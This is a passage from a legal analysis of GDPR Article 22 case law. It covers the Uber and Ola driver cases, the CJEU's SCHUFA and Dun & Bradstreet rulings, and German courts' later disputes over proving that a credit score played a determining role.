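| Explanation of the automated decision | Uber had to provide it | Uber could refuse it |

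All four cases presumably involved the same software, protocols and team. The legal result depended on what someone did with each case, as in the ICO's example of the hiring manager who reads only some applications.

The interview showed only that someone at Uber had dealt with this driver personally before the decision took effect. It did not show that the interviewer had the authority to keep the account open, understood how the software worked, or paid attention to the answers, all of which the Spanish regulator would want to know. The court did not need to settle those points, because Uber had given a specific fact about the case and the driver had not challenged it. The court would have faced a harder question if the driver had said that the interviewer merely read out a decision already made.

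BDK Advokati concludes from the case that people must have a real opportunity to give their view before a controller makes a decision based on automated processing, but that reading may be too broad. The court treated contact with the driver as evidence that someone had reviewed the case. It did not require an interview in every review. An employee can properly assess a loan application from the documents alone. In a fraud case, though, the driver is often the best person to explain an odd pattern of trips, so an investigator who never asks is more likely to be relying on the software.

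An organisation could respond to the ruling by adding a short call to each case and changing nothing else, but that would also be a token gesture. The relevant questions would then be what the caller could do with the driver's explanation and whether any driver had ever kept an account by giving one.

### What Uber had to explain

The three drivers won a right to information, but its scope was limited. *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a case note on the Uber and Ola judgments (Metikoš, 2023), explains that the Court of Appeal restricted the right to an explanation under Article 15 to decisions that Article 22 covers. The court accepted that the Dutch text could also include partly automated decisions, but preferred a narrower reading based on the English and French versions. This limit gives companies an interest in arguing that a human reviewed their decisions.

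Metikoš thinks that reading is defensible but wrong, partly because of the words "at least" in the article. He points out that the Austrian data protection authority granted a request for such information in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. Under the Austrian approach, a company would gain less by showing that a person had taken part in the decision, and the interviewed driver might still have learned how the software contributed to the accusation.

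For the other three, the Court of Appeal required Uber to disclose which factors it had considered and how much weight they carried at an aggregate level. Uber objected that this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters evade its checks. The court rejected these concerns as grounds for withholding everything, since Uber could disclose some information without revealing its secrets.

On 5 October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not complied with the order in the case of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* puts the penalty at €4,000 a day with no upper limit, so the €584,000 covered 146 days. The union was a party to the dispute and its account is partisan, but the European agency Eurofound also records that the court found against Uber.

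According to the ADCU, Uber had provided more information about the human review but nothing meaningful about the profiling, the factors or the logic of the software. Uber also argued again that the decisions had not been automated. In a news report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*, Uber said that the accounts had been flagged because of "very specific circumstances" and that human teams had reviewed the decisions. The judge refused to reopen the question of whether the decisions were automated. Because the Court of Appeal had already treated the reviewers' role as symbolic, Uber could not comply with an order to explain the automated part by describing the reviewers better.

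### Ola, ride allocation and pay

Drivers also sued Ola, another ride-hailing company. The District Court accepted Uber's account of its Risk team in March 2021. On the same day, it ordered Ola to reveal more about the data behind suspensions and wage penalties, as UK Human Rights Blog (2021) reports. The court classed Ola's deductions from drivers' earnings as automated decisions, according to ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*.

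The Ola appeal, also decided on 4 April 2023, dealt with the company's "fraud probability score", its earning profiles of drivers and its allocation of journeys. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, one of the main issues was whether the decisions had legal or similarly significant effects. Metikoš reports that the court granted most of the drivers' requests across the Uber and Ola cases. These findings are less relevant to rubber-stamping than the deactivation case, in which the human role was the main point in dispute.

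The second Uber appeal, on matching drivers with passengers and setting fares, also concerned the effects of automated decisions. The Court of Appeal looked at the ride allocations as a whole and found that they determined how much work drivers could do through Uber, and therefore their income, even though losing a single ride has little effect on a driver's income. It took a similar view of fares, because the system sets one for every passenger a driver carries.

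Human review is hardly practical at this scale. A company can ask two employees to agree before it closes an account, but not before each ride. If many small automated decisions together have a significant effect, the company will usually have to rely on an exception in Article 22(2) rather than argue that human review takes the decisions outside Article 22.

That issue is now part of a larger collective action, summarised in WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*. A Dutch foundation alleges that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without any human involvement, and that no exception applies. It claims to act for people who have driven for Uber since December 2020 in seven countries, including the Netherlands, France and the UK. It wants Uber to stop and to pay compensation. Its economists' preliminary estimate is that 48% of the drivers in a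 Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year.

### The fine of 2026

The Dutch data protection authority's fine of €824,990,000, announced in August 2026, arose from different complaints. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of Uber drivers. The EDPB says that there were 171 drivers and that the case concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, the Dutch authority led the investigation, in cooperation with the CNIL.

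The Dutch authority objected that Uber had automatically suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and had permanently closed accounts if the ratings stayed low. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little about automated decisions. Uber has since ended the practices that the authority found unlawful.

The Dutch authority's view of temporary suspensions differs from that of the District Court in 2021. The court agreed that software imposed them, but thought they had no lasting effect, since Uber had told it that drivers regained access as soon as they made contact. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority considered the effect significant because drivers with a blocked account cannot take rides or earn money from them. On this approach, a company cannot rely on a careful human review at the end of its process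 if software has already stopped someone from working.

The fine offers much less guidance on how to recognise a nominal review. According to the CNIL, the Dutch authority based its finding on a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions, so it did not have to decide whether a reviewer had enough authority, time or information. The summaries of the decision do not list permanent deactivations for fraud, which Uber said its Krakow team handled, among the practices it covers. The Court of Appeal's judgment remains the more useful precedent for assessing a team of that kind.

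Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) dates the decision to 17 August. Uber has appealed, and the EDPB reported on 8 October 2026 that there was no final judgment. If Uber argues on appeal that its employees took part in the deactivations, the court will need to know what they did in each case, and a general description of the procedure may again not be enough.

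## How the SCHUFA ruling moved the decision to the score

In the Uber case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined what the company's employees had done before they closed a driver's account. Eight months later, on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in a credit case that an automatically produced credit score can itself be the decision that Article 22 restricts, if the lender draws strongly on it. The court did not examine what the lender's employees had done. Nobody takes part in calculating such a score, so an employee who later signs the refusal letter does not make that decision a human one.

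### The refused loan

A lender turned down a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that reports on consumers' creditworthiness. SCHUFA's scores estimate how likely someone is to do something, such as repay a loan. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, SCHUFA assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that she will behave as the group did. Nathan Genicot reports in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) that OQ's score was 85.96%.

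OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms. It would not reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. CIPL (2024), a law firm's privacy think tank, writes that SCHUFA claimed to have performed only "preparatory acts" for the lender's decision.

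Many lawyers would have agreed with SCHUFA. *The European Union general data protection regulation*, an overview written before the ruling, gave credit scoring as an example of automation that appeared to escape Article 22, since in theory the score only helps a manager decide. It said the article would probably have little practical use. According to Noguera (2024), in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*, companies generally assumed that a final human step kept them outside the rule.

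OQ complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority found no breach of the German rules on scoring and rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which doubted SCHUFA's defence on both factual and legal grounds.

The factual reason for treating the score as the decision was how lenders used it. In *Conclusions de l'avocat général*, the independent opinion that the Court of Justice receives before it rules, Advocate General Pikamäe (2023) quotes the Wiesbaden court's findings at length. A person at the lender could in principle still intervene. A good score did not guarantee a loan, because the lender might want security or doubt the investment. But a consumer with a poor score almost never got a loan, even if the investment otherwise looked profitable.

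The court ruled this way to close a gap in legal protection. If the lender's refusal were the only decision, SCHUFA would have made no automated decision and would not have had to explain one under Article 15. The lender might have had to explain its refusal, but it could not have explained how SCHUFA arrived at the score, so OQ could have asked both companies and still not learned why she had scored badly.

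In October 2021 the Wiesbaden court therefore asked the Court of Justice whether a score is already a solely automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. This was the first case in which the Court was asked to interpret Article 22, as *The ECJ's First Landmark Case on Automated Decision-Making* (European Law Blog, 2023) noted after the hearing.

### The reasoning, paragraph by paragraph

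The Court of Justice of the European Union begins in paragraph 43 with the three conditions for Article 22 and takes each in turn.

In paragraphs 44 to 46, the Court reads "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Pikamäe had considered the objection that a score is only advice. He accepted that a decision, unlike a recommendation, must be binding in some way, but thought a score could meet this requirement if the lender's process left no real room to depart from it.

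The Court addresses "solely" only in paragraph 47. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question described the score as automatically established, so the Court considered the condition met. Pikamäe explains this better, noting that nothing in the file suggested that anyone at SCHUFA had individually assessed a person before the software produced the score.

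In paragraphs 48 and 49, the Court relies on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" where the score is too low. It reasons that such a score therefore affects the applicant at least significantly. The Court concludes in paragraph 50 that where a score "plays a determining role in the granting of credit", producing it is itself a decision under Article 22.

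Genicot points out that it is odd for the Court to discuss the lender's reliance on the score under the effects, since that reliance is what turns the score into a decision. As a result, the only human involved, who is at the lender, comes up just when the Court asks how much the score matters. The Court never asks whether that person's involvement prevents the decision from being "solely" automated.

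The Court of Justice also bases this reading on the purpose of Article 22. In paragraphs 61 and 62, it reasons that treating the score as mere preparation would risk circumvention. A process could seriously affect someone yet avoid all of Article 22's requirements because one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan. In paragraph 63, the Court adopts the Wiesbaden court's point that this would leave a gap, since the agency would have no duty to explain the score and the lender generally could not.

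### A prohibition that nobody has to invoke

In paragraph 52 of the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union reads Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which a company can breach even if nobody complains. The article gives people a "right not to be subject to" certain decisions, and on an ordinary reading such a right might apply only when someone exercises it, as with the right to object to direct marketing.

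The Court refers here to Pikamäe, who based the same conclusion on recital 71 and the structure of the article. Article 22(2) lists the situations in which a company may make solely automated decisions, which makes most sense if these decisions are otherwise forbidden. The Court's reading is binding, although the argument from the word "right" is not absurd.

The prohibition matters for credit scores because few people would know they had something to object to. An applicant whose bank refuses her credit may not realise that another company scored her, let alone that the score may have decided the outcome. Under the Court's reading, the agency needs an exception before it produces a score of this kind, whether or not she finds out about it.

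### Where this leaves the employee's signature

The judgment does not say who at the lender refused OQ's loan. Noguera writes that a bank employee made the final decision, but that is not in the Court's account of the facts. The Court did not need to know who decided, because even if an employee had handled the application, she could not have taken part in producing the score, which was complete before it reached her.

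Under the Working Party's guidelines, the question is whether the person behind the refusal had real influence over it. The Court instead asks how much an earlier step with no human in it affected what came later.

| | Working Party's guidelines | Advocate General | Court of Justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act that may be the decision | The lender's refusal | The score | The score |
| What brings it under Article 22 | Nobody gave the refusal meaningful consideration | The score predetermines the refusal, and nobody can break the link | The lender draws strongly on the score |
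| Role of the lender's employee | Real review takes the refusal outside the article | Her involvement must be unable to alter the result | Not assessed separately |

Suppose the bank in the earlier example buys its scores from an agency. The employee reads each file, looks at payslips and savings, and has the authority to approve a loan, but she turns down almost everyone with a low score. By the Working Party's test, her refusals are probably human decisions. Even though she reviews each file, the agency's score may still be a solely automated decision, because the bank draws strongly on it.

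Her review still matters, because the score no longer determines the outcome if she regularly lends to people with low scores based on what she finds in their files. The relevant evidence is therefore different from that in the Uber case, where the Amsterdam court wanted to know what someone had done about each driver. The finding in *SCHUFA* concerned how lenders generally treat low scores.

A drawback of that shift is that refusal rates, like override rates, can be the same whether employees review files carefully and agree with the score or never open them. Yet the Court of Justice of the European Union cites little else. The Wiesbaden court had somewhat better grounds, because it found that lenders refused people with poor scores even when the investment looked profitable. This suggests that the score outweighed other considerations.

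In paragraph 63 the Court leaves open the possibility that the bank's refusal also meets the conditions of Article 22. If the bank's employee only copies the agency's result into a letter, the agency and the bank may each have made a solely automated decision about the same applicant.

### Does "solely" still mean anything?

The ruling can be criticised for replacing the legislation's strict word, "solely", with the Court's own looser word, "strongly". A lender that draws strongly on a score may also consider other things. *SCHUFA* therefore extends the article to some of the cases the Commission had worried about earlier, in which people give a computer's output too much weight.

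Pikamäe gave the wording more weight than the Court did. He wrote that the text limits how it can be interpreted, so the automated processing must remain the only justification for how the lender treats the applicant. People could take part in the process only if they could not affect the causal link between the score and the outcome. The lender's rules and practices should generally leave it no discretion. He thought the Wiesbaden court's findings pointed to such a process, in which the lender's own decision was a formality.

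The Court used none of these stricter phrases in its answer. It also left out Pikamäe's proposed requirement that the lender rely on scores as a consistent practice. A lender with no fixed practice could therefore fall within the Court's wording but not Pikamäe's.

The Court's reading can be defended on the text. The Court did read "decision based solely on automated processing" broadly, as *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) says, but only by stretching the word "decision". It gave "solely" its ordinary meaning and applied it to the production of the score, where no human took part. If SCHUFA's staff had assessed each person before issuing a score, the "solely" condition would presumably not have been met.

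The ruling also has a practical defence, because almost any decision can be divided into a calculation and a final act by someone who relies on it. If "solely" applied only to the final act, a company could avoid the article by adding a person at the end, and enforcement would depend on finding out whether that person did any real work. OQ could not have observed what happened inside her bank, just as the drivers could not see into Uber's office in Krakow.

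The judgment is less clear about how strongly a lender must rely on the score. The English version uses three phrases that differ in meaning: the lender draws "strongly" on the score, the score plays a "determining role", and a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". A score that counts for half of a lender's assessment might satisfy the first phrase but not the others. In the French text of the Wiesbaden court's question, the lender bases its decision on the score "de manière déterminante", or decisively. Both versions are translations from the court's German, but the French fits better with paragraph 50 and with the facts. The safer reading is that a score must usually settle the outcome, not just be one important factor. German courts have since disagreed about what counts as a determining role, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party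 Decisions*.

The finding about what lenders usually do covered only poor scores, and a lender might still refuse someone with a good one. So the score seems to determine refusals but not approvals. The ICO's example of the hiring manager is similar, since he rubber-stamped red candidates but read the answers of green ones. Before the ruling, Binns and Veale's *Is That Your Final Decision?* had listed selective automation, where a process is automated for only some of the people it covers, among five complications in applying Article 22 to decisions with several stages. The Court did not say whether a score counts as a decision about an applicant who got the loan.

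### A bank that scores applicants itself

The Court's answer in paragraph 73 concerns a score that a credit agency produces and a third party uses. Many banks calculate their own scores, and it is uncertain whether the ruling applies to those scores.

Part of the reasoning applies easily to a lender that calculates the score itself. If the concept of a decision is broad enough to include a probability, nothing in paragraphs 44 to 46 makes this depend on who calculated it. The effects on the applicant are also the same. Pikamäe noted that a lender could carry out the whole process itself or contract out the profiling and scoring, and that Article 22 does not require the process to be handled by one body or by several. He thought the deciding factor was whether the process let the score predetermine the loan decision.

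The argument about circumvention is harder to apply to a bank that runs its own model. Paragraph 61 expressly refers to a situation with "three stakeholders", whereas such a bank has access to all the information and can explain the score if it has to. In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, Boardman and Lölfing, lawyers at Bird & Bird, see the gap that arises when a bank lacks this information as the reason for the Court's broad approach. They suggest that there may be scope to treat situations without that gap differently.

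The argument is reasonable, but the gap that remains when one company both scores applicants and decides on their applications is larger than it suggests. A bank that knows exactly how its model works still has no duty under Article 22 to explain it if an employee's review makes the refusal a human decision. The applicant may then get no explanation because the bank doesn't have to share the information, even though it has it.

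Limiting the ruling to cases with three parties would also have strange results. Two applicants could have the same data and score, and equally brief reviews by an employee, but the score would count as a decision under Article 22 only if the applicant's bank had bought it from another company. Banks could then avoid the ruling by building their own models, which would be a poor outcome if the aim is to reduce circumvention.

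Whether *SCHUFA* applies to in-house scores makes little difference to a bank whose employees merely sign, because the Working Party's test already treats those refusals as solely automated. It matters to a bank whose employees consider each file but nearly always follow the model. Under the guidelines, Article 22 probably doesn't cover that bank's decisions. If *SCHUFA* applies in-house, Article 22 may cover them, even though the employees are doing what regulators have asked. The judgment doesn't resolve this conflict, and a bank in that position would be unwise to rely on its reviews alone.

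### What a score's maker can know

An agency sells the same score to many clients. Suppose one bank automatically rejects anyone below 90%, while another treats the score as a minor factor alongside income and savings. OQ's 85.96% would be a decision when the first bank used it but not when the second did, although SCHUFA had done the same work for both.

Genicot welcomed the ruling overall but thinks its main practical problem is that an agency would need to know in advance how its clients will use the score. The agency has to inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data. Landlords, employers and insurers may also use credit scores, each in their own way.

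He suggests treating every score from a credit agency as a decision, whatever its later use. The US *Fair Credit Reporting Act* works somewhat like this. It requires agencies to disclose a person's score, for a reasonable fee, and the key factors that lowered it, however the score is used. His proposal would be much easier to apply, but it would also extend Article 22's prohibition to scores that had no significant effect on anyone, which is hard to reconcile with the article's wording. A duty to explain every score would be easier to justify than a prohibition on producing scores.

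Boardman and Lölfing call the Court's factual premise "questionable" because, in their experience, agencies typically insist in their contracts that lenders should not base a decision on the score alone and should consider other factors. They therefore expect the judgment to be hard to apply.

Their description of the contracts may well be accurate, but a contract only shows what a lender promised to do. The ICO's hiring manager had training that required a review of every candidate, and Uber had protocols for its investigators, but neither the training nor the protocols showed what happened in practice. The Wiesbaden court relied on what data protection authorities had learned from supervising the industry, which is better evidence of how lenders behave than a standard clause.

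The Court of Justice also relied on the national court for these facts, since its own role in this type of case is to interpret EU law. Its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), says that scoring is prohibited in principle only "in so far as" SCHUFA's clients give it a determining role. So if the contracts do lead lenders to weigh other factors, the ruling does not apply to the scores they use. Boardman and Lölfing accept this, and so think it is an overstatement to say that the ruling affects every provider of predictive AI. Noguera expects the ruling to matter in insurance, housing, health and employment, which is compatible with their view if clients in those fields give a supplier's output the same determining role.

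An agency that wants to stay outside Article 22 now has a reason to find out how its clients use its scores. It could, for example, ask them how often they lend to people with low scores, and check the answers. But it cannot control what they do, and a client that introduces a fixed cut-off without telling the agency could change the legal status of scores the agency has already sold.

Pikamäe still defended making the agency responsible. He argued that the score is the source of any harm, that many lenders may use it, and that the agency is usually the only one that can correct or erase the data behind it. He also argued that the applicant should not be worse off because her bank delegated the work.

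### What the agency needs once the score is a decision

A score that meets the Court's test is unlawful unless an exception in Article 22(2) applies. Consent is an unlikely basis because, as Boardman and Lölfing observe, someone who refused consent would probably suffer for it, so the consent would not be freely given. They think an agency could argue for contractual necessity. Article 22(2)(a) refers to a contract between the person and "a" controller, so it does not clearly require the contract to be with the company that made the decision. The agency would still have to show that the score was necessary for the loan contract.

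The Wiesbaden court thought only a national law could justify SCHUFA's scoring, and the one candidate was Paragraph 31 of Germany's data protection act. That provision requires, among other things, a scientifically recognised statistical method and does not allow scores based only on someone's address. But it regulates the use of scores and not their creation, so the court doubted that it could authorise SCHUFA's scoring. The Court of Justice of the European Union left that question to the Wiesbaden court. It added that a national law of this kind must respect the GDPR's general principles and legal bases, and cannot fix in advance how to balance a company's interests against a person's. Without a valid law, SCHUFA would breach the prohibition. Germany has since drafted new legislation on scoring.

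The safeguards are awkward to apply when two companies are involved. Article 22(3) provides for human intervention by the controller, and the agency is the controller for the score. The agency's employees can recalculate a score but cannot grant a loan. The bank's employees can grant the loan, but Pikamäe doubted that a lender could check an assessment it had not made. An applicant may therefore have to get the agency to correct her score and then ask the bank to reconsider. Neither judgment requires the bank to reconsider.

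### What *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* added

*SCHUFA* established that the maker of a score may have to explain it, but not how much the maker must reveal. Pikamäe had written in his opinion that trade secrecy could justify withholding an algorithm but never refusing to give any information, and that the person scored should generally learn the factors and their weight at an aggregate level. Less than three weeks after the opinion, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to provide much the same. The Court of Justice did not rule on the point until 27 February 2025, in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

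The case shows that a right to information may achieve little in practice. After a mobile operator refused her a €10 contract, the woman won an order from the Austrian data protection authority, and in October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court confirmed that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed her rights. The company had told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It disclosed nothing more after losing, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had done enough. She went back to court, and the Vienna judges appointed an expert to determine what the company should disclose.

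The expert's demanding list included the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given the woman for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would receive the same value. To let her check the result, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice paused the proceedings until it had decided *SCHUFA*. The Vienna court did not withdraw its questions afterwards, because that judgment had not answered them. The eventual ruling requires the company to explain its method in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used, which is a less technical standard than the expert's list.

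The Court calls this a "genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for her. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain why the score it disclosed differed from the result of its actual profiling. If it had withheld the profile it sent to the operator, she was entitled to that too.

The ruling also means that an Austrian provision on trade secrets cannot apply. The provision excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would endanger a business secret, but the Court held that a member state cannot fix the balance between access and secrecy in advance for all cases. SCHUFA originally told OQ that its factors and weights were secret. That answer would no longer be enough by itself if her score was a decision under Article 22.

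Langenbucher and Bauer (2025), in *Explaining credit scores*, doubt that the ruling helps consumers. They focus on the Court's suggestion that a company could say how far different data would have changed the result. An applicant might learn that she would have passed with one fewer credit card. Such an explanation protects trade secrets well because it reveals little about the model as a whole. But the company chooses which of many possible examples to give. It can pick those that make its model look sensible and leave out one that suggests discrimination, and someone without access to the model would find it hard to notice.

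They also criticise the Court for giving people no right to the formula, because experts could explain it to ordinary people. The Court said only that a formula is not enough, which does not quite prohibit disclosing one but gives no clear right to it either. They propose a neutral body, probably a public one, to inspect the model and write standardised explanations. The Court's procedure for trade secrets is slightly similar, since a regulator or judge may see what the applicant cannot. However, that procedure depends on a dispute, and a regulator with no technical staff might struggle to tell whether an explanation was selective.

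Langenbucher and Bauer also point out that the Austrian woman probably faced two automated decisions. Dun & Bradstreet calculated her score, and the mobile operator seems to have compared it with a fixed minimum. The case concerned only the score. To learn why that score was too low for a €10-a-month contract, she would have to ask the operator about its minimum. If an employee had approved the refusal, the operator could still argue that a human had made this second decision.

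## What claimants must prove after SCHUFA

The Court of Justice left it to national courts to establish whether a lender's decisions really depend on a score. If a woman sues a credit agency for an explanation of her score, the court must therefore establish how far the bank that refused her relied on it. She cannot see the bank's file, and often the agency cannot either, so the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof.

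German courts disagreed about this for more than two years. According to PayTechLaw, the Wiesbaden court, which had asked the Court of Justice the original questions, had still not given its final judgment in OQ's case about two years after receiving the answers.

On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, took a middle position that favours claimants. The claimant still bears the burden of proof, but if an agency sent her score to a company that turned her down at around the same time, courts must presume that the score played a determining role unless the agency casts doubt on that.

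### Courts that presumed a determining role

In Germany, a regional court (Landgericht, LG) heard each of these claims first, and a higher regional court (Oberlandesgericht, OLG) heard any appeal. Several regional courts made it fairly easy to prove a determining role, though for different reasons.

The Leipzig court went furthest, holding in May 2024 that an abstract risk was enough, so a claimant did not have to show that any particular bank had relied on her score. It prohibited SCHUFA from calculating and passing on scores automatically. The abstract-risk test is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's ruling, under which a score counts as a decision only if the lender draws strongly on it. Because an agency can never rule out that some client will do so, almost every score would count as a decision under the Leipzig approach.

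In March 2025, the Bamberg court inferred from companies' commercial use of scores, and from letters banks had written, that the score was clearly a determining criterion, though not necessarily the only one. According to PayTechLaw, the court awarded the claimant €1,000 and prohibited SCHUFA from producing and communicating that person's score by exclusively automated means.

A month later a woman in Bayreuth won €3,000. She had applied to several banks for consumer loans of around €2,500 to €3,000, and all had refused, mostly without giving reasons. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), LG Bayreuth presumed that companies would not pay for SCHUFA's scores if the scores made no difference to them. It added that in mass business, which is largely automated, it would be very unusual for a lender to review a refusal individually after a bad score. It expected lenders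 to weigh more factors for large loans.

The fact that a bank paid for a score is, alone, weak evidence that the score plays a determining role, since the bank might treat it as one factor among ten. The argument about small loans is stronger, because a bank makes little money on a €2,500 loan and has little reason to pay an employee to look for grounds to grant it.

Despite the presumption, the woman still had to show that a company had refused her a specific contract after asking SCHUFA about her. The judge went through the list of enquiries with her one by one, and she ruled some out, including one from a newspaper publisher that was still supplying her. The court also excluded enquiries that SCHUFA had answered without a score. SCHUFA said it did not know about the refusals. The court doubted that this was a permissible answer, because SCHUFA had contracts with the banks and could have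 asked them.

LG Bayreuth also ordered an unusually precise explanation. For each piece of data, SCHUFA had to state what the woman's score would have been without it. This limits the agency's freedom to choose flattering examples, a freedom that had worried Langenbucher and Bauer. The court rejected the woman's request for a general ban on automated scoring because it thought that lawfulness depended on the individual case. She had to pay three quarters of the costs.

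A regional court in Bremen awarded another €1,000 to a man who could not rent a home or get insurance because of his score, as Logan reports in *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*.

### Courts that wanted proof about the individual decision

The higher regional courts were much stricter. In its June 2025 notice *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar*, the Nuremberg court (OLG Nürnberg) explained why it intended to dismiss a man's appeal as obviously hopeless. SCHUFA had told three banks that he was a "very critical risk", with a 1.93% or 3.92% probability of meeting his obligations. He argued that everyone knows people with such scores do not get credit.

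The court agreed that a bad score often makes a contract unlikely, but it did not accept that the score was therefore the reason the claimant was refused. One bank had refused him an overdraft. SCHUFA denied sending that bank a score. It had reported two payment defaults and an entry in the public register of debtors, and the court thought that a bank would normally refuse credit on those facts alone, even if it had also received a score. Another bank had refused him a property loan after receiving only the register entries and no score.

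The court also pointed out that SCHUFA does not know people's income or assets. A lender has to look at these itself, and the court considered them more important than past payment behaviour when someone wants to borrow a particular amount. OLG Nürnberg cited two decisions from Munich in support.

The point about the property loan is convincing, because a bank that received no score cannot have relied on one. The point about the overdraft is less convincing. Payment defaults lower a score, so people with very bad scores will often have defaults on file. If those defaults always explain the refusal as well as the score does, the people with the worst scores will find it hardest to prove that the score mattered.

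The claimant had no way to fill this gap. A German court can require the better-informed party to give details, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had done with Uber. The Nuremberg court declined to do so because SCHUFA knew as little about the banks' decisions as the claimant did. It also thought he already had enough protection, since Article 22 applies to the banks too. But he also wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated his score, which a bank usually cannot explain.

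The Nuremberg court also took a relaxed view of human review. It required the reviewer to have the necessary information and competence and to take real responsibility for the decision, but it would let her only pick out implausible results. This comes close to what regulators expect if she has to open each file to find them, but if she only scans a list of scores for odd values, the ICO would regard most of the decisions as solely automated.

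The Higher Regional Court of Munich issued several similar notices in 2025. In its notice of 14 July, the court found no basis for a general ban on automated scoring as long as the claimant had not shown what was wrong in the specific case (OLG München, 2025). It said the GDPR requires courts to weigh the interests in each case.

### What the Federal Court of Justice decided

The leading case before the Federal Court of Justice, I ZR 227/25, concerned a man who had asked SCHUFA in 2023 what data it held on him. The answer, which Pfitzer (2026) describes in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, contained a table of every score SCHUFA had sent to companies in the past year, with ratings for types of data such as earlier payment problems or the length of his credit history. Across several enquiries from the same bank, the probability that he would pay ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and SCHUFA did not explain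 the difference.

The higher regional court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to tell a man, among other things, how it weighted the most influential criteria in his scores. It thought he did not need to show that a score had harmed him. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed and overturned the order. It held that calculating a score is a decision, but that the score affects someone significantly only if another company largely bases its decision about a contract on it. SCHUFA said it calculated one of the man's scores, the "base score" of 20.22%, only for his own information. If that is true, he has no right to an explanation of that score.

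The Federal Court of Justice then made the determining role much easier to prove. It accepted that none of the three parties has all the information. The Nuremberg court had concluded from this that SCHUFA did not have to say more. The Federal Court of Justice instead eased the claimant's burden of proof, because the right to an explanation would otherwise be worthless and EU law requires national courts to make EU rights usable in practice. The claimant therefore has to show only that the agency sent a score to a company, and that the company or an affiliate made an unfavourable decision about a contract close to that time. It is then up to the agency to cast doubt on the presumption that the score played a determining role.

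According to Pfitzer, the ruling expressly departs from the stricter approach of the higher regional courts in Munich and Nuremberg and four others. It also answers their argument that the law requires banks to examine creditworthiness themselves, on the ground that such a duty does not show how much weight the score carries in practice.

Hubrig's commentary on the ruling, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), compares the score to lightning and the refusal to thunder, because the court assumes a connection when one closely follows the other. Hubrig says that the burden of proof has been reversed. This goes slightly too far, because the claimant still has to prove that the score played a determining role if the agency produces good evidence of another reason for the refusal.

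Hubrig's main criticism is that people have a right to learn how a score works only after they have been refused a loan or a flat because of it. This is a real drawback, because a tenant who plans to move next year cannot use that right to check whether her score will be a problem. But the Federal Court of Justice had little room to avoid it, since it tied the right to Article 22, which requires a significant effect.

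SCHUFA presented the outcome as a victory, and formally it was one. The court sent four parallel cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), and Hesse's *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026) notes that SCHUFA does not have to provide more information for now. But if the claimants can show the refusals, SCHUFA's tables from 2023 will not be enough. It will have to explain how it arrived at each rating, how it weighted the types of data against each other, and why the scores differed so much. The same court treated the weighting as a trade secret in 2014, according to Blasek (2025), but it no longer accepts such a blanket objection.

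The ruling concerns the right to an explanation and does not decide whether the presumption also applies to claims for damages or requests that a court prohibit a score. The condition in Article 22 is the same in all these cases, so courts will probably find it hard to justify a different standard. Anyone claiming damages would still have to prove the harm.

### One refusal under both standards

Suppose the loan applicant from the earlier example applies to her bank for €3,000. On Monday the bank asks an agency about her and receives a low score and a note of one unpaid bill. On Wednesday the bank refuses the loan in a letter that gives no reasons. The agency later gives her a list of what it sent and when. Neither she nor the agency has access to the bank's file.

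| | Munich and Nuremberg, 2025 | Federal Court of Justice, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| She shows the score and the refusal two days later | Not enough | Enough for a presumption |
| The agency points to the unpaid bill | Another plausible reason, so she has not proved her case | Probably not enough unless something shows that the bank relied on it |
| The agency says banks must check income themselves | Counts in the agency's favour | Does not show how much the score mattered |
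| Nobody produces the bank's file | She loses | She wins on this point |
| The file shows that her income could not cover the instalments | She loses | The agency may defeat the presumption |

The Federal Court of Justice does not appear to have dealt with the unpaid bill, so that row is the least certain. An agency will argue that a default is a concrete reason and not just a general possibility. But if a default on file alone were enough, the presumption would fail in many of the cases the court created it for.

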